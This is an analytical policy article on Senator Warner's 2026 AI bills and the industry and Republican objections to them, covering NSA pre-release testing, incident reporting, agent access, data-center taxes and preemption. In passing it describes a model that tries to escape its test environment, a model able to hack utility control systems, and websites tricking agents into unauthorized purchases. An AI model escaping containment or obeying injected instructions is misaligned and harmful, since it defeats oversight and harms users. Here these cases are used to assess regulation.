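Under the July bill, developers would give the NSA's AI Security Center the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the software needed to run it. Warner had proposed such a center as part of a 2024 bill, and Congress wrote it into law in the intelligence authorization for fiscal 2025.

A separate Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would develop the tests for deciding which capabilities pose a serious risk. Its members would come from five federal agencies and outside government, including experts affiliated with AI developers. They could not take part in decisions that would directly benefit their employers. Developers would also have to list each frontier model in a public registry, and could contest whether a model belonged there.

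After testing, the NSA would share guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions." *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, described the result as a mandatory checkpoint without formal licensing. A developer would not need approval to release its model and would not have to fix what the testers found.

The bill would fine a developer only for failing to give the NSA access on time, not because the NSA's review was slow. The penalty clause is confusing on this point because it counts each day a model is on the market without the NSA's guidance. Before suing, the attorney general would have to give the developer seven days to comply, which would require withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. This is the only situation in which the bill could push a model off the market, and it does not depend on how dangerous the model is. The minimum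 fine comes to $36.5 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

The bill's incident reporting system would cover safety as well as cybersecurity. The bill defines a safety incident as an event that "materially increases" the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. NIST would run a public database of incidents and give priority to severe ones. It would have to consult the developer before publishing a safety incident, and the underlying reports would be exempt from public records requests. These protections might encourage companies to report embarrassing failures, but reporting would be voluntary.

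The July bill's largest gap concerns unreleased models. The duty to give access depends on a commercial release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so OpenAI could have followed the bill exactly and still had the same incident.

The September bill comes closer to dealing with that problem. Gatz reported that its AI Safety Board, a permanent body in the Commerce Department, would set standards for securing the environments where developers test models that can find and exploit software flaws. The board would also set standards for what data and tools AI agents can use and how much authority they have. Roll Call reported that the bill would also require safety plans from frontier developers.

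Safety groups had set out their minimum demands eight days before Warner and Schatz introduced the bill. In a letter published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and more than a dozen others asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. The signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, both known for focusing on catastrophic risk.

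The July bill does not meet the first demand because its standards are optional, but the September bill does. Government testing and outside experts on the Board partly meet the second, although access for a federal board is not the same as an independent audit. As for the third, when he blocked the bill, Ted Cruz complained that federal standards must also deal with state laws, which suggests that Warner had left those laws alone.

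### A dangerous capability on day ten

Suppose a developer submits a new model on the last day allowed, and ten days later government testers find that it can break into water utilities' control systems without human help.

Under the July bill, 11 days would remain before release, during which the NSA could warn the developer and recommend safeguards. The bill would also create a test bed where operators of critical infrastructure could try the model against their own systems, so utilities might have time to start fixing the flaws. That would help, since another model with the same ability would probably follow. But the developer could ignore the guidance and release the model on day 21 without a fine, because it had given access on time. King & Spalding noted that the bill would not delay the release if the testers needed another month.

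The bill's guidance clause covers security threats to the models and foreign actors' use of models for hacking, weapons or surveillance. A finding that the model tried to escape its test environment does not clearly fit either category. The NSA would presumably tell the developer anyway, but Warner wrote the clause with spies and hackers in mind, and the people most worried about catastrophic risk also fear the model's own behavior.

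Under the September bill, the testers would have 35 days left and the Board would have more leverage. If one of its standards already required safeguards against this kind of hacking, releasing the model without them would break the law. If no standard applied, the Board would have to write one, and federal agencies rarely finish a binding rule in five weeks. If the Board did not finish in time, the developer could legally release the model with its new ability. The reporting deadlines would apply only if the discovery counted as an incident, for example because the model had broken into a real utility during the test.

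The Board probably could not stop a release directly, since neither Roll Call nor Gatz reported that it could order a developer to hold back a model. It might get the same result through a standard that made certain safeguards a condition of release. A company could still release the model and pay the penalty, which would be at most about $91 million for one violation lasting a full year, though few companies would want to be caught openly breaking a federal safety law.

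Other proposals are more direct. Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, although it would also override state AI laws. Anthropic, an AI developer that Warner wants to regulate, has also proposed a blocking power in a confidential draft, but only for models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026)). A model that could shut down water systems might well meet that test, so on this point Warner's bills appear weaker than Anthropic's proposal.

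### Guiding AI or stopping it

Some members of Congress think testing is the wrong remedy. On September 23, the day before Warner and Schatz introduced their bill, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, unveiled legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Earlier that year, he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, proposed halting construction of AI data centers until the country had "strong national safeguards."

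Warner said the data center moratorium "would be idiocy." He later regretted the word but still opposed the moratorium, telling Semafor's audience that nobody could stop the innovation because the tools were "already unleashed into the world." He described his July agenda as "not slowing innovation but guiding it."

His argument works better against recalling existing models than against a ban on building stronger ones. Nobody can retrieve a model that people have already downloaded, but Congress might still have power over the next one, which a developer may need enormous data centers to train. Warner could reasonably answer that an American ban would not bind China, but that argument is about competition and doesn't settle what the government should do if a model fails its tests.

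His September bill also fits awkwardly with his slogan, because a binding safety standard will sometimes delay a release. A standard that never did would add little to the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at the White House on the day Cruz blocked the bill. Warner seems to have accepted some of this. In his statement that day, he said AI systems must "remain under human control," which is closer to the safety groups' language than anything in his July speech.

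By September, Warner was arguing that safety should come first, as his critics had long wanted. In his clearest answer to the charge that he neglects the gravest risks, he told the Senate that "if we don't get safety right," Congress "may miss" the problems of workers, AI agents and national security as well. He said he had stripped the bill down as far as possible and left out his other proposals.

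## Industry and Republican objections to cost and central authority

Business groups and Republicans object that Warner's bills would cost too much and give the federal government too much power, whereas safety groups wanted him to regulate AI companies more firmly. The technology industry made its cost argument mainly against the SAFE TECH Act. Its big trade groups have published little about his 2026 bills, and the most detailed criticism of those comes from tax analysts, lawyers and Ted Cruz.

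### Paying to win a lawsuit

The SAFE TECH Act would make it harder for an online service to end a lawsuit before the expensive stages begin. If a contractor sued a neighborhood forum over a member's complaint about his work, for example, the forum might have to go through discovery, when each side collects documents and questions the other's witnesses, and then a trial if the facts were still in dispute. Even if the forum won, it would usually have to pay its own lawyers, as each side does in American lawsuits. A contractor who knew this could offer to settle for slightly less than the forum's expected legal bill.

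Savage, Kumar and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Senators Propose Substantial Revisions to Section 230's Protections for Online Providers*, predicted this kind of pressure and expected it to fall hardest on small providers. They also thought websites would start requiring liability insurance before hosting paid content. They overstated the bill's effect when they wrote that it would "expressly forbid" early dismissal, because judges can sometimes dismiss a case early on an affirmative defense.

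The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Twitter, worried about lawsuits from bad actors. Its president, Matt Schruers, said in Next TV's *Senate Democrats Target Section 230* that the law lets companies act against them without their "being able to litigate their way back in front of users." Companies would also have to pay to defend those suits, though Schruers did not mention this cost.

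Shoshana Weissmann of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that a service could not avoid the expense by checking paid posts more carefully. In *The debate about Section 230 resurfaces*, she said that services are no better at judging the legality of paid content than of free content, whether they host millions of items or a few dozen.

Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that is often hostile to large technology companies, thought the bill would help them. Its deputy director, Evan Greer, told Common Dreams that the bill would "solidify the monopoly power" of Facebook and Google while "crushing small sites." She named Patreon, Bandcamp and Etsy among the services at risk. Her reasoning is sound up to a point, since a lawsuit costs a small company nearly as much to defend as a large one. But Greer gave no figures, and CCIA's defense of Section 230 suggests that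 the large companies did not see the bill as helping them.

Warner replied that Section 230 had given platforms a "Get Out of Jail Free" card while they ignored criminal behavior on their sites. He and his cosponsors added that plaintiffs would still face "steep obstacles," according to Next TV. That argument does not account for what platforms would spend defending lawsuits they win. Warner could have exempted small services, but the SAFE TECH Act has no size threshold. He has used one in other technology bills, including the AI AGENT Act.

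### Opening large platforms to AI agents

The AI AGENT Act would apply to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who wants an outside AI agent to do her shopping. Amazon would have to give the agent access on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. If she used Amazon's own Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

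Companies that provide agents would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), keep records of what their agents do, and refrain from using customers' data for advertising. Users could not waive these duties.

Warner anticipated some of the platforms' objections. The June draft, as described in his office's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026), would let a platform limit how often an agent makes requests, charge for excessive traffic, and block an agent for privacy or security reasons. A platform that blocked an agent would have to file a public report with the FTC and give the agent's provider time to fix the problem (the draft suggested 14 days), and the provider could appeal. A platform that blocked many agents would spend a lot of time defending those decisions.

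The bill's largest gap is that it does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, imagines a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than she expected. The loss could fall on her, the hotel, the platform or the agent's provider. The same question arises when a malicious website tricks an agent into an unauthorized purchase. The June draft would have told the FTC to develop proposals for preventing such losses, which leaves companies to build the system before they know their liability. Fines could also be large, because the FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation.

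Goodman, a Rutgers law professor sympathetic to the bill's aims, doubts that anyone can yet produce the reliable records of an agent's reasoning that the bill would need. She also objects that an FTC registry would let an agency under the president's control decide which agents Americans could use on the largest platforms, because the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

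CCIA, the trade groups NetChoice, TechNet and Chamber of Progress, and the think tank ITIF do not appear to have published responses to the bill. The American Fintech Council, which represents financial technology companies and banks, supports it. Its *AFC Letter in Support of AI Agent Act* (2026) praises the plan for technical standards and the limited preemption clause, which would override state laws only where they conflict with the Act. Some of the council's members run personal finance apps and might gain from guaranteed access to large platforms, so its support is weak evidence of what the platforms think.

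### Data centers and job losses

The disclosure rules in the U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would cover any data center with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not it runs AI. Operators would have to report monthly water and electricity use, greenhouse gas emissions, backup power and long-term supply contracts. For new facilities, they would have to submit estimates 180 days before opening. The bill would void confidentiality agreements that prevent these disclosures. Fines would be up to $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for a knowing violation.

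An operator needs many of these figures to pay its utility bills, so compiling them should be fairly cheap. Losing secrecy probably matters more than the expense to a company negotiating for land and power. King & Spalding also pointed out that the bill names no federal agency to collect the fines, and that states could choose to enforce the rules themselves, perhaps much more strictly in some states than in others.

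The tax rules set no minimum size for a data center. They would deny bonus depreciation to any data center with at least one graphics chip if at least 20% of the facility is used for AI, unless it earned one of the top two LEED ratings or met an approved equivalent. The bill does not define how to measure that 20%, and the result could differ depending on whether it is based on floor space, electricity or computing time.

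Suppose a company spends $100 million on servers. With full bonus depreciation, it deducts the entire cost in the first year and, at the 21% corporate rate, saves $21 million in tax. Under the ordinary schedule, it would save $4.2 million in the first year and the rest over the next five. The total saving is the same, but under the ordinary schedule the company loses the use of the money in the meantime, worth about $2.3 million if it could earn 7% a year.

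This explains the timing of the revenue estimated in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, by Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors immediate deductions. The paper estimates that the bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036, nearly all of it in the first five years, and that from 2034 the government would collect slightly less than it otherwise would. Warner's workforce fund has the same weakness, because most of the money it would spend is tax the Treasury would have collected later anyway.

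Lautz and colleagues warned that the bill could drive AI investment overseas, but they projected only a small long-run loss to the economy, below 0.05%. Their revenue estimate is uncertain because it assumes that 10% of the data centers would earn a qualifying LEED rating and that half would pass the 20% test. Under other assumptions, the total ranged from $17.5 billion to about $47 billion.

Not all free-market analysts want to protect tax breaks for AI. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also feared that blocking data centers would send business abroad, but he predicted that companies would build them "without all the subsidies" and proposed ending those subsidies. His comments, reported in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, concerned incentives in general rather than Warner's bill.

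The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main lobby, does not appear to have commented on the bill. The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* attacked "discriminatory tax penalties" in a similar plan from Ron Wyden, but Wyden's plan would also add a tax on data centers' gross receipts, so that criticism does not necessarily apply to Warner's bill.

Sen. Mark Warner's jobs bill with Josh Hawley would require less of companies. Warner's office says the bill is meant to help the government measure AI's effect on jobs, wages and hiring. Employers would find it hard to decide which losses to report. If a firm buys an AI system, loses a client and cuts 50 jobs in the same quarter, its managers may not know how many of the cuts AI caused. They would also have a reason to choose a low number. Warner has said that chief executives play down AI job losses in public, and it would be hard to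 correct for that while relying on their own reports.

### The objection on September 29

Warner asked the Senate to pass the AI Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, saying he had not met a senator of either party who thought Congress could stand still. Cruz objected, saying that he shared the concern about AI safety but that the bill would give too much authority to the new AI Safety Board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges," wanted any federal standard to deal with state laws, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner," Roll Call reported.

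Cruz was right that the bill was being rushed. Warner and Brian Schatz, both Democrats, had introduced it only five days earlier, it had no number, and unanimous consent would have skipped committee review and a recorded vote. But Cruz was developing his own alternative with little openness. He was negotiating it with Senate Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and they had not released a text. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not part of the talks, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

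His complaint about authority is harder to assess because he did not explain what the judges would do. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's rules in court, so judges would probably have some role under Warner's bill too. Cruz may have wanted them to make the initial decision. Two weeks earlier, Stan had reported that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a "duty of care" on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and to let the government block unsafe models. If that was the Thune-Klobuchar-Cruz draft, as the timing suggests, Cruz was willing to give the government more direct power over a release than Warner had proposed, and their disagreement would be about who should hold that power.

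Relying on judges has an advantage, because a president cannot fire them for an unwelcome ruling. But a court enforcing a duty of care usually acts after someone has been hurt, while the Board could set its standards beforehand.

Schatz and Andy Kim defended the bill on the floor. Schatz questioned whether companies would regulate themselves. Kim acknowledged that some companies had taken steps to reduce the risks, but pointed to the safety incidents they had disclosed in recent weeks. In the remarks Roll Call reported, neither answered Cruz on the Board's powers or on state laws.

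### The voluntary alternative

President Trump and technology executives signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" the same day. It makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely," lists steps companies should take, and states that writing those steps into law may eventually make sense. When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust the executives to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the commitment's internal controls and layers of outside review.

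Thom Tillis, Warner's Republican partner on the 2024 AI security bill, also said that regulation should start with the industry. Roll Call reported on September 15 that he wanted companies to work out their own rules and how to enforce them, and that he said Congress could write some of those rules into law. A voluntary approach is faster than legislation and avoids the new bureaucracy that Cruz dislikes, but it also lets companies back out when safety costs them money, as Schatz feared.

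### China and state laws

Johnson's main argument against regulation was that the United States could not impose a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China." That argument addresses the halt Bernie Sanders proposed, but Warner also opposes a moratorium. His September bill would require 45 days' access before a release. Trump's June executive order invited companies to submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, as King & Spalding noted, so the two sides differ by about two weeks on timing. Binding standards would burden developers more, because they could require expensive changes to a model or delay it for much longer.

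Warner answered that America "doesn't have to choose" between leading in AI and setting rules, and that its leadership depends on getting those rules right. He has not shown that safety rules would help American companies compete. The evidence that they would hurt is also thin, because Johnson and Cruz did not estimate how much delay the bill would cause.

Some of the companies they want to protect have asked for regulation. On September 9, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities," according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Lehane wrote two weeks before Warner introduced the September bill, so he was not endorsing it, and a large company may favor rules that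 smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Still, lobbying for binding rules by one of the industry's leaders makes it difficult to argue that any such rule would cripple the industry. Thune did not accept that argument either, saying that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me," as Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026) reported in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*.

Cruz's point about state laws is stronger. California recently enacted laws on the independent assessment of frontier models and on registering AI auditors, so under Warner's bill a developer might answer to both California and the federal Board. NetChoice (2026) told the FTC that guidance cannot replace preemption and asked the agency to advise Congress on a national framework set by statute. NetChoice had also signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026), along with the Consumer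 Technology Association and R Street's Adam Thierer. NetChoice and the other signatories were addressing AI policy in general, not Warner's bills.

Preempting state laws would be a fair trade for a strong federal standard, but not for voluntary promises. Cantwell opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. A House bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would preempt state laws on AI development for three years and require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The bill has lost support among safety advocates and some Democrats because of the preemption clause. Warner supports preemption in some cases. His data center bill would override state contract law that protects secrecy agreements, and his AI AGENT draft included a limited preemption clause. He could offer Cruz something similar for frontier models.

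The rival talks have done no better than Warner's bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported in September that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go. Cruz's talks with Klobuchar had stalled by the day he blocked Warner. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Warner said on October 1 that he would keep pushing his own bill (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Neither effort appears to have reached a vote by early December, with less than a month left in the current Congress.
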